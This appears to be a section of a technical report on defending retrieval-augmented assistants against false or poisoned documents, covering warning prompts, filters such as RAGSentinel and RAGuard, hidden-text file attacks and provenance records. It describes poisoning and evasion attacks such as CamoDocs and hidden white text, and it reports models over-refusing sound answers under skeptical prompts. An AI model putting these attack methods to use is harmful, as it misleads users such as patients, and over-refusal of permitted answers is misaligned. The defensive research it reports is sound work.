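The 65% doesn't mean that GPT-5 makes more mistakes overall, because a model can repeat more of the falsehoods it receives while inventing fewer of its own. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT conversations with web browsing available, 11.6% of answers from GPT-5-main, one version of the model, contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o.

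The 7.67% may also overstate how well the warned model could tell true from false. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a test without trustworthy information can't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that distrusts everything. The published results for GPT-5 don't show how often the warning made it doubt a real but rare disease.

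Warnings help less when the falsehood concerns real medicine. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* tested a longer warning on three models from 2026, with 600 questions each. The warning lowered the success rate of one class of misleading statements by 10 to 14 percentage points, but they still succeeded 28.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.4% on Qwen3.6-27B. A misleading claim about a real drug is harder to recognize than a disease that doesn't exist, so a hospital shouldn't expect a rate as low as GPT-5's 7.67% with its own charts.

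That warning also included an instruction to ignore added context that conflicted with accepted medical knowledge. In a system that retrieves new guidelines, the same instruction could make a model ignore a genuine change in treatment.

Reminders can also help when the danger is an unsafe instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 open-weight models and 601 cases. Reminders to verify a request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. But in about a fifth of the groups of ten repeated runs, the answers fell into more than one category, so one good answer after adding a warning is weak evidence that the warning works.

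### What happens when the model knows what is false

A model can identify a falsehood and still act on it. *MedRedFlag* contains 1,103 health questions from a Reddit forum. A clinician had answered each one by correcting a false or unsafe assumption. In one illustrative example, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She needs to see a doctor immediately, so instructions for removing it at home would be unsafe. GPT-5 warned her not to try removing it if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it.

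The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored whether each answer corrected any of the false assumptions and whether it still gave advice based on them. GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88% of its answers but gave such advice in 73%. GPT-5 also scored the answers, and it agreed with physicians on 93% of the labels they checked.

The researchers then tried three remedies:

- They asked the model to identify false assumptions before answering.
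- They gave the model a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's answer.
- They gave the model five retrieved passages of medical reference text.

The table shows how often each model still gave advice based on a false assumption.

| Remedy | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 60% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| Asked to find false assumptions | 72% | 55% | 52% | 67% | 56% |
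| Told which assumptions were false | 60% | 33% | 39% | 40% | 49% |
| Given reference text | 67% | 49% | 52% | 43% | 63% |

When given a list of which assumptions were false, the models corrected at least one in 92–100% of their answers but still gave advice based on the false assumptions in 33–60%. No warning could identify the falsehoods more reliably than that list, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The paper suggests that training rewards models for answering the question asked, even when a doctor would decline to.

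Asking the models to find the assumptions themselves hardly changed how often they corrected one, but they did give less unsafe advice. The reference text reduced both corrections and unsafe advice. MedGemma, for example, corrected an assumption in 71% of answers without the text and 36% with it. With only 100 questions, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

The false assumptions were in patients' questions, and a model may ignore a false sentence in a document more readily than it refuses a request. The scoring was also strict. An answer that gave instructions for removing the splinter failed even if it recommended emergency care. Still, the results suggest that a warning should tell the model what to do about a suspected error. In the earlier apixaban example, the hospital could tell the assistant to leave a doubtful dose out of the discharge letter and ask a pharmacist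 to confirm it. The hospital would have to test whether this wording works better than a general caution.

### The cost of too much doubt

Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 documents, of which 100 are false. A warning reduces the number of falsehoods it adopts from 65 to 8, but raises the share of true documents it rejects from 1% to 3%, or from 999 documents to 2,997. The warning prevents 57 adoptions but makes the assistant reject 1,998 more true documents, about 35 for each adoption prevented.

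The exchange looks better when false documents are more common, even if the model responds to the warning in exactly the same way:

| False documents in 100,000 | Adoptions prevented | Extra true documents rejected | Extra rejections per adoption prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 6 | 2,000 | 351 |
| 100 | 57 | 1,998 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 1,140 | 1,960 | 1.7 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning that suits an assistant reading the open web may be a poor choice for one reading a well-kept laboratory database. The harm from doubting a true document also depends on what the document is about. A patient could die if the model ignores a true note about a penicillin allergy, whereas doubting a true note about a supplier's opening hours only leads someone to make a phone call.

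*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of telling models to doubt their documents, and found a substantial drawback. It gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets were sound, some lacked the answer, and some contained one passage in which a false answer replaced the true one. The table shows how often the models answered instead of declining. Declining was the right response when the set contained the false passage.

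| Instruction | Answered with the false passage | Answered with sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Decline if the passages contain too little information | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason step by step about whether they contain enough | 37.8% | 78.5% |

Letting models decline to answer stopped some false answers, but it also stopped 378 answers to questions with sound passages. About 46% of those 378 had been correct. These models were good at noticing missing information, answering at most 1% of the time when the passages lacked the answer, but a false passage appeared to contain the information they needed.

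The study also tested a stricter check, in which the model answered once with the passages and once without them, and declined to answer if the two conflicted. This reduced the share of questions answered with the false passage to 13.3%, but it also cut the share answered with sound passages to 33.4%, which would make an assistant close to useless.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss each question and vote on the answer. When all three had read a false passage, adding one sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. When the passage was true or absent, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

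That result doesn't rule out the drawback in the invented example. The tests with true passages used only 98 to 148 questions per task, while detecting a rise in rejections from 1% to 3% would take roughly 770 independent documents for each version of the prompt. Many of the questions also concerned common sense or morality. A model can answer such questions correctly even if it ignores a true passage, but it needs the document to give a patient's last potassium reading.

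A warning should make a model more doubtful of bad evidence than of good evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with 203 questions about clinical trials. They replaced the real treatment in each question and its trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models then judged what the trials showed, and could answer "uncertain".

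A skeptical prompt made the models choose "uncertain" more often, but they still barely distinguished real treatments from replacements such as a bowling ball. Even with this prompt, every model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for replacements than for real treatments, on average. This is partly defensible, since the models were asked what the trials showed, not whether anyone should use a bowling ball as medicine. As in *MedRedFlag*, pointing out the problem wasn't enough. Two small models still tended to follow the false trials after being explicitly told that the evidence was implausible or dangerous.

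Models can doubt true statements even when they haven't been warned to, and the right prompt can sometimes reduce this. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) looks at genuine entertainment articles that models wrongly classify as fake. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker reduced these false alarms, with no sign that it missed more fake articles. Similar attempts with GPT-5.2 had little effect, so developers can't assume that a warning that works for one model will work for its replacement.

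Testers who measure this drawback in their own system should include surprising but true documents, such as reports of a real dose change or a rare disease, because a model told to doubt its documents is most likely to reject those. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) has a suitable design, running each cautionary prompt on the same 61 cases with expert input and with harmful input.

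### Where warnings are likely to fail

A wrong but ordinary fact about a patient, such as a false "nil known" in an allergy field, should be especially hard for a warned model to catch. The tests above don't cover such a case, so the evidence is indirect. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, models given a false passage declined to answer 82% of questions that required several linked facts, but only 52% of simpler ones. The paper suggests that replacing a name often broke the connection between the linked facts, which gave the models something to notice. A wrong allergy entry usually doesn't break any such connection.

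The same study has more direct evidence on falsehoods beyond a model's knowledge. On the simpler questions, where Llama had the most knowledge, comparing its answers with and without the passages cut the share it answered with a false passage from 74.3% to 10.4%. Phi, a small Microsoft model, declined 95% of the multi-step questions when it had no passages, so it rarely had an answer of its own to compare, and its rate only fell from 13.6% to 13.0%. Even the strongest model would have no answer of its own to compare if the question were about the terms of a private contract.

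Long documents might weaken a warning because the model reads so much text after it, but there is little evidence either way. Omar and colleagues found slightly higher odds of adoption in the short versions of their cases, not the long ones. Mo and colleagues got the same findings with full trial articles as with abstracts. Neither study isolated the effect of length on the warning, and neither result is much evidence about a chart with hundreds of pages and one false line.

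Attackers who expect a warning could make their documents look more trustworthy. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) studies false evidence that becomes more elaborate over five rounds of refinement. The share that mentioned a time rose from 3.8% to 45.8%, and the share that named a source rose from 0.8% to 28.2%. A warned model that looks for dates and sources would therefore find them more often. These figures don't show how much of a warning's benefit an attacker could undo, because the experiments with warnings used falsehoods that nobody had adapted to the warnings. A hospital can include this threat in its own test by showing the warning to the people who write the false documents and letting them revise the documents.

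## Filtering documents and checking answers

A warning prompt leaves the model to find the false statement by itself. Software outside the model can help at three points: when a document enters the corpus, when the retriever returns it, and after the model drafts an answer. At entry, the software has only one document to check and no user question. After retrieval, it has a question and several documents to compare. Once there is a draft, it can look up specific claims elsewhere.

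### Comparing the extracted text with the page

An assistant usually reads text that other software has extracted from a file, and this text may differ from what a person sees in the file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet with a total of 1,000,000 and a number format that displays figures in thousands. Excel shows $1,000, but a widely used extraction tool gives the model 1,000,000. If the column is headed "in thousands", a model could read the total as a billion. An attacker could exploit the difference, but the format is also common in legitimate spreadsheets.

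Li examined ten extraction tools and found 31 places in Office files where at least one tool's output differed from what people see. In 19 of these places, a tool extracted text that people can't see, and in 12 it dropped text that they can. In one test file, some tools left out a footer that gave a pump's pressure limit.

A stronger model can't correct this kind of error. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text of four misleading files, ten times each. All three models gave the wrong reading every time, but were right every time with text from clean versions of the files. In the document application Notion, none of Li's attacks worked on Grok 4.6 because the model also used an image of the page.

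Li's defense, Prism, uses the file's formatting rules to work out what Office would display, and gives the model that text. It recovered the visible content of 28 further test files and took about half a millisecond per document. When the reading order depends on the layout, as in most presentations, Prism has to render each page as an image, which takes about 12 seconds per document. When used only to check files, it flagged five of 193 harmless ones (2.6%), and several of those did contain text outside the visible area.

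PDFs need a similar comparison. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a check of the stored text can miss content that appears only in the image of the page, and character recognition can miss text hidden in the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found few false alarms for hidden text but many for unusual fonts, especially in academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 high-confidence font warnings, and all were false alarms. A hospital that imports journal articles could reasonably ignore the font warnings and keep the rest of the check.

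Comparing the extracted text with the page would have exposed the white text in the Connecticut filings, but it would not catch the cold-milk note, because that sentence is visible.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A filter for visible falsehoods has to find a few false documents among a great many true ones. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 100 false ones, and a filter catches 95% of the false documents and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones:

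| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 95 |
| True | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 0.94%. At five minutes per document, staff would need about 840 hours to review all the flagged documents, and five false documents would still be in the corpus. If the software deleted everything it flagged, it would remove about 105 true documents for each false one. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one true document in 10,500.

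The filter in this example is better than some real ones. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize altered passages from their text alone. It caught about 23% of the altered passages in a test on Natural Questions, and about 85% of the passages it flagged were altered. But half the passages in that test were altered. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine passages. At those rates, it would catch about 23 false documents in the corpus of a million and wrongly flag about 40,000 true ones.

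Sending the flagged documents through a second filter can help a great deal. If the second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 190 documents would still be flagged, and nearly half of them would actually be poisoned. Real filters often misclassify the same unusual documents, so the gain would probably be smaller.

The filter's flags are also more often correct when it checks passages after retrieval, at least for questions that an attacker has targeted. If one retrieved passage in five is false, as in Karunanidhi's experiment, about 96% of the example filter's flags are correct. For questions that nobody has targeted, nearly every flag is still a false alarm.

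Prism partly avoids this problem because it can correct the extracted text without rejecting the file, so nobody has to review a flag.

### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads all the retrieved passages together, a single forceful falsehood can outweigh several true statements. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defense called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. One version works like this:

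1. The retriever returns a set of passages, usually ten in their tests.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

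The software counts keywords because a simple vote would treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different answers. A simple vote is enough for multiple-choice questions, and it illustrates the method's guarantee. If the true passages put one answer ahead by more votes than there are false passages, the false passages can't change the winner, whatever they contain.

Suppose a hospital's assistant retrieves five passages about a drug whose maximum daily dose is 40 mg. Four give the correct dose and one falsely gives 400 mg. Each passage produces one vote, so 40 mg wins by four votes to one, however persuasive the false passage is. If three of the five passages are false and agree on 400 mg, the wrong dose wins by three votes to two.

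The true passages also have to answer the question and agree with each other. Suppose only one of five passages is false. Of the four true ones, two say 40 mg, one gives an old limit of 30 mg, and one doesn't mention the dose. If the false passage also says 30 mg, the vote is tied.

With one false passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of the short-answer ones. The attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time, less often than the guarantee allowed for. The guarantee fell to zero when half the passages were false. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set, and a nurse can't use it to check whether the answer on her screen is covered.

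### What RAGSentinel guarantees

More recent work removes suspicious documents before the main model reads them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, called an encoder, to turn the question into a list of numbers, then does the same for the question combined with each document. The difference between the two lists represents that document's effect.

RAGSentinel limits unusually large effects and subtracts the average, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share. It then finds the geometric median, a central point that a minority of extreme values can't move far. It drops documents that lie too far from this point and from their nearest neighbors. The main model answers from the remaining documents closest to the consensus, using at most half of the original set, rounded up.

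Quan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the main model receives exactly that number of documents and none of them is false. Fewer than half of the retrieved documents may be false. The true documents must have similar effects on the encoder, and every false document must differ enough from every true one. Part of the proof limits how far false documents can move the central point away from the average of the true ones:

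maximum shift = k / (k − 2f) × D

Here k is the number of documents, f is the number of false ones, and D is the largest distance between any two true documents. With five documents, one false document can shift the center by at most about 1.7 × D, and two can shift it by at most 5 × D. With three false documents, the formula gives no limit.

In the five-passage example, if one passage is false and the other conditions hold, the model receives three true passages and no false ones. The guarantee doesn't apply if three are false, and if those three agree with each other, the software may well treat them as the consensus and drop the two true passages.

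This guarantee covers which documents reach the model, not whether the model answers correctly. It also requires the false documents to differ enough from the true ones, whereas the guarantee from RobustRAG's vote holds whatever the false documents contain. Nobody can check this requirement without already knowing which documents are false, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents won't differ enough.

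Both methods measure disagreement rather than falsehood. In the earlier credit example, either method would probably favor the three old documents over the committee's notice, the only document that gives Harlow's correct limit.

### How much accuracy the filters cost

Quan and colleagues compared several defenses on three small models and three sets of public questions, usually with one false document among ten. One of these, an older defense called TrustRAG, looks for suspicious clusters of documents and also uses the model's own knowledge. The table shows averages of the published results for the PoisonedRAG attack.

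| Defense | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel was best at blocking the attacker's answer, but TrustRAG answered more questions correctly. A hospital might prefer RAGSentinel for drug doses, where one particular wrong answer could kill someone, and TrustRAG for questions where a missing answer does as much harm as a wrong one.

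RAGSentinel lowered clean accuracy by an average of six percentage points across all nine combinations of model and question set, and by 15 in the worst case. As evidence that it preserves accuracy, Quan and colleagues cite one combination in which accuracy did not fall. RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, where the attacker's answer appeared 29% of the time. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, which is probably why RobustRAG's method of answering from each document alone works badly on them.

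RAGSentinel's results got worse as the share of false documents rose. With two false documents in ten, the attacker's answer appeared less than 14% of the time, but with four, it could be more common than the correct answer. Four in ten is still a minority, so the failures presumably occurred because the documents didn't meet the other conditions.

Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked but couldn't query the encoder did only slightly better. Quan and colleagues leave the stronger attack, in which the attacker can query the encoder, as an open problem. This matters because the encoders they used are free to download, so an attacker might guess which one a company has chosen.

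### Leaving out one document at a time

RAGuard also has two layers. The first retrains the retriever to give altered passages a lower rank. The second has the model answer once with all the retrieved passages and then again with each one left out. It gives every passage a suspicion score:

score = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, u)

Here s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and u is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. The software removes the passage with the highest score before the model writes its final answer. With five passages, the model has to answer six times just to calculate the scores.

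Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of altered passage: those with invented statements added, those with key facts reversed, and those with misleading steps of reasoning. With 10% of the test data altered, the attack succeeded on seven of the 69 questions where an altered passage was among the candidates. Retraining the retriever reduced this to five, and the second layer reduced it to zero. But at the other three poisoning levels they tested, more attacks succeeded with the retrained retriever than with the standard one.

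No attack succeeded in 69 tests, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test attacks may also have been too easy. A language model created them by rewriting genuine passages without tuning them to the retriever, and Kumar and colleagues state that this may underestimate the strength of real attacks. They hadn't yet tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG.

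The team also trained a classifier on measurements such as how much an answer changed when a passage was missing. It caught 79% of the altered passages, but only 53% of the passages it flagged had been altered. Some of the measurements required knowing the correct answer, which a system in actual use wouldn't have.

In tests of RAGuard on an unaltered corpus, the standard retriever found the correct passage for 28.2% of questions and the retrained one for 30.1%. With both layers active, the figure was 31.4% when 10% of the data was altered and 27.4% when 30% was. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, or what the second layer does when every passage is true.

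Two false passages that agree can defeat the second layer, because removing either one leaves the other to support the same answer. A true passage can also look suspicious if it contains a fact found nowhere else. Kumar and colleagues list both weaknesses. In a patient's chart, for example, the only note that mentions a penicillin allergy might change the answer more than any other, so RAGuard could remove the note the doctor needs.

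### Defenses that rely on surface traces

Many filters look for surface traces, such as the way attackers tend to write false documents. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can avoid many of these traces. Across seven defenses, its attack succeeded 62% of the time on average with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack planted ten false documents for each question, enough to outnumber the true ones in the context and defeat a majority vote.

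An aggressive filter can stop more attacks, but it may leave the model with too few documents to answer correctly. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark with fictional content that no model could have learned in training. With no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA it discarded only 13%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The model could answer 37% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents, which hid some of the harm.

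Patient charts and company files are more like NeoQA in this respect. A filter that does little harm on public trivia questions could make an assistant useless for a question about a private contract.

### Checking an answer against its own documents

After the model drafts an answer, software can check whether the retrieved documents support each statement. This works well for catching facts the model invented, but it can't catch a falsehood in the documents themselves. If the assistant recommends cold milk, the checker finds the same recommendation in the discharge note and approves it. The checker may also reject a correct answer as unsupported if the assistant ignores the note and says that milk won't treat the bleeding.

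Li saw Claude Opus 5.5 make this mistake with the misleading budget. The model compared the total of 1,000,000 with the individual items and correctly concluded that the total was their sum. But the items came from the same extraction tool as the total, so they didn't match what a person saw in Excel either.

A more useful check compares the draft with sources that are independent of the retrieved documents. The software splits the draft into separate claims, looks each one up, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. For a discharge letter, it could compare the apixaban dose with the prescription record and the advice about milk with a guideline from the publisher's own site. It shouldn't treat a claim marked "not found" as true or false, and if the claim concerns a dose or an allergy, it should refer the claim to a person.

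### A second model as auditor

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits drug recommendations. A model answers a medical question, and another step extracts the drug and the condition from the answer. An auditor then searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts from regulators. If it finds the drug unsafe, it sends the answer back with the reason. The system allows up to three retries and declines to make a recommendation if it finds no safe option.

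The team wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose best answer was once a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. One is rofecoxib, a painkiller that came off the market in 2004 because of heart risks. The audit reduced unsafe recommendations by about 53% across the models tested, mostly by getting them to refuse.

The expected answer was always a drug the team counted as unsafe, so the test couldn't show how often the auditor would reject a safe one. Counting drugs with a strong warning as unsafe is also debatable, since doctors still prescribe many of them.

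The same model wrote the answers and audited them under different instructions, so it probably misses some of the same errors in both roles. The benefit more likely comes from the outside evidence and the auditor's ability to block an answer. Evidence alone may not be enough, since in one of the team's examples GPT-5.3 found in its own search that a drug had been withdrawn and still recommended it. A hospital that builds an auditor would do better to query the regulator's database directly, because an open web search can return another false page.

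### Automated citation checking

Legal citations suit this kind of checking because the cited decision exists outside the brief. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested it at Princeton in *Who Checks the Citations?*, using 1,300 short texts. Most were excerpts from real appeal briefs, and the researchers had inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The AI agents in the test could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

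GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding agent, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms.

| Error | What the checker needs | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database lookup | over 80% |
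| The name and citation belong to different cases | A database lookup | over 80% |
| The quotation is inexact | The text of the decision | 95.2% |
| The decision doesn't support the claim | The text of the decision | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% |

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier summary of the project, reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of these errors, so the result seems to depend heavily on the setup.

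Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. Demir and Canbaz's test gave models the right court decision, and the best model made few mistakes. The two tests differ in other ways, but much of the difficulty seems to be finding the text.

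Long briefs would be even harder. GPT-5 used up its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the texts, which typically contained only two citations, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. The agent also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made in the original briefs. But CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so checking that requires another source.

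## Recording where each document came from

An automated checker can compare an answer with a guideline or a court decision, but the result means little unless the checker's copy is genuine and current. The wording of the copy doesn't show whether it is, so the checker needs a provenance record, which shows who wrote the document, when, from what source and with what later changes.

### What to record

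The model receives passages rather than whole files, so each passage needs a link to its record. The table shows a record, with invented names, for the correct dose in the earlier apixaban example. The last column gives the matching fields in HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of the FHIR standard for exchanging health records.

| What to record | Example | FHIR field |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Apixaban 5 mg, twice a day | target |
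| Author | Dr. Ana Ruiz, cardiologist | agent |
| Organization | Northfield Hospital | agent, "on behalf of" |
| Time of the decision | March 3, 2026, 10:40 | occurred |
| Time of the entry | March 3, 2026, 11:05 | recorded |
| Version and edits | Version 2; version 1 had 50 mg, a typing error | entity, role "revision" |
| Source | Prescription 4471 | entity, role "source" |
| Approval | Tom Reid, pharmacist, March 3, 2026, 14:20 | a second Provenance record |
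| Withdrawal | None | a further record, role "removal", if someone removes the entry |

Each FHIR record covers a single activity, so the pharmacist's approval needs its own record. HL7 doesn't require every system to keep versions or unique identifiers, so a hospital should check whether its software keeps them.

Suppose a clinic note lists a dose of 10 mg twice a day, and the note's record shows that a nurse copied it from a discharge letter written two years earlier, when the patient had a blood clot. The note alone gives no reason to doubt the dose, but the record shows that it was for a treatment that ended long ago. If nobody knows where an old statement came from, the record should show "unknown" rather than a guess.

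The system should also log which passages it gave the model for each answer. Citations can't replace this log, because the model writes them itself. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the documents an answer cites from those that changed it. For example, a model could cite the prescription but take the dose from the clinic note.

### Hashes, signatures and standards

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a hospital that stores a guideline's hash can detect later changes to the file. An author can add a digital signature by using software to sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but that person may have stolen the key.

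Signatures usually cover whole files, but a RAG system cuts files into passages. The software therefore has to check the signature before splitting a document, then attach the result to every passage. It should also keep old versions of each document so that staff can see which version the assistant used on a particular day.

Several standards cover parts of this work:

| Standard | What it covers |
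|---|---|
| W3C PROV | A general way to link a thing, the activity that produced it and whoever was responsible |
| FHIR Provenance | The same model for health records: who created, revised, removed or signed an entry |
| FHIR AuditEvent | A log of events, including who read or used a record |
| C2PA content credentials | Signed statements about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials | Signed claims about a person or organization, such as a medical license |

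Some health systems are beginning to combine provenance records with signatures. The *Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform* (2025), a draft national specification from the country's Ministry of Health, uses FHIR Provenance to record who wrote clinical documents and to sign them.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide source citations, but none provides cryptographic proof of where the documents in a corpus came from. An organization that wants such proof has to add it. *TrustRAG* (2026), a different system from the filter of the same name, proposes a design that checks hashes, which is an exact test, and ranks documents by relevance and by a credibility score that still depends on someone's judgment.

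### Rules that software enforces

No single ranking of sources works for every kind of fact. A hospital might trust its laboratory system more than staff notes, and staff notes more than web pages, but the best source on an allergy is usually the patient.

Software can enforce rules based on these trust levels. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) attaches labels to messages and tool results, carries them forward as the model works, and makes a tool call only if the labels satisfy a policy. The wholesaler in the earlier example could require that any credit limit in an order come from the accounting records. If the assistant took Harlow's old limit from the sales wiki, the software would block the order, however confident the model was.

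The labels have to carry over when text is rewritten. The usual rule is that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. In *SPA* (2026), for example, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so an attacker can't make a false statement look reliable by getting the assistant to summarize it. The same rule can apply to saved memories, which are often stored without a record of their source.

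*SPA* also checks what the user sees, and it can redact an item that isn't trusted enough while showing the rest. This matters for advice because a false dose shown to the user can do harm even if the model never calls a tool.

However, the "untrusted" label tends to spread to everything, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Suppose each passage independently has a 5% chance of coming from an untrusted source. With 20 passages in the context, about 64% of answers would inherit the label (1 − 0.95^20). Some systems limit this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. Another remedy, endorsement, lets someone approve particular text for a particular purpose. For instance, a pharmacist could accept an outside hospital's medication list for one patient.

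### Labels that the model has to weigh

Showing the model each document's source and date is easier, but it relies on the model to weigh them properly. These labels are only more text in the context, and the model may ignore them.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the models' choices shifted. When nothing else distinguishes the reports, a model should choose the source with the better record, which would produce a shift of 100 percentage points.

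| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-5.4 could always identify the better source when asked, but this rarely affected its choice. Better prompts helped some models. Restating the facts about each source increased the shift in choices for two earlier 27B Qwen models, from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging those facts in a ledger added little, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the shift to about 65 points in both. In a smaller Qwen model, the shift stayed below 1 point with every prompt. Developers who show source labels should include instructions for using them, then test whether swapping the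 labels changes the answers.

Repeating a claim can outweigh the label showing its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organizations. The models generally preferred claims from government sources and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media accounts. When two social media accounts backed the same claim in separate tables, the models' answers moved toward that claim by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 models chose it over a government agency's claim. Including one account's table twice had nearly the same effect (30 points), although it added no new source. When a single table named both accounts, the effect was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's claim.

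A RAG system could merge copies into one passage that lists all its sources, though real copies are rarely identical. Telling the models to ignore repetition wasn't enough in most cases. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the bias by up to 79% in one small model.

A label helps even less when the only available document is a bad one. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a document with the web address of an unreliable source, such as a fan fiction site, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. Every model still answered from such documents more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when they also had a reliable document, and reasoning models did best. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3. Asking a model to rate its documents first may not help much either. In a small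 test in *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised a score for truthful answers from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Which version of a law applied

As de Martim explains in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a retriever that looks for similar text can't determine which version of a law was in force on a given date. Suppose someone asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added housing to Article 6 in 2000. Successive versions of the article share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together. The retriever may even favor the wrong version, since the current text mentions housing and the 1999 text doesn't.

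A record of validity gives each version a start date and an end date. Software can then choose the version for which:

start date ≤ date in question < end date

France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 31% in 2019 and 28% in 2020. A question about 2019 should retrieve the document that gives the 31% rate, even though the 2020 document is nearly identical.

De Martim also separates when a law has effect from when an official system recorded it. If parliament passes an amendment in November, a database adds it in December, and it takes effect in January, a lawyer asking what the law was in December needs the old text. The record should also name the official act that began or ended each version, so someone can check the dates.

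A system that tracks only amendments to a law would miss changes in how courts interpret it, even if its history of the text is complete. Brazil's constitutional clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988, but in 2009, 2016 and 2019 the country's Supreme Court changed its position on whether a convicted person could go to prison before the final appeal.

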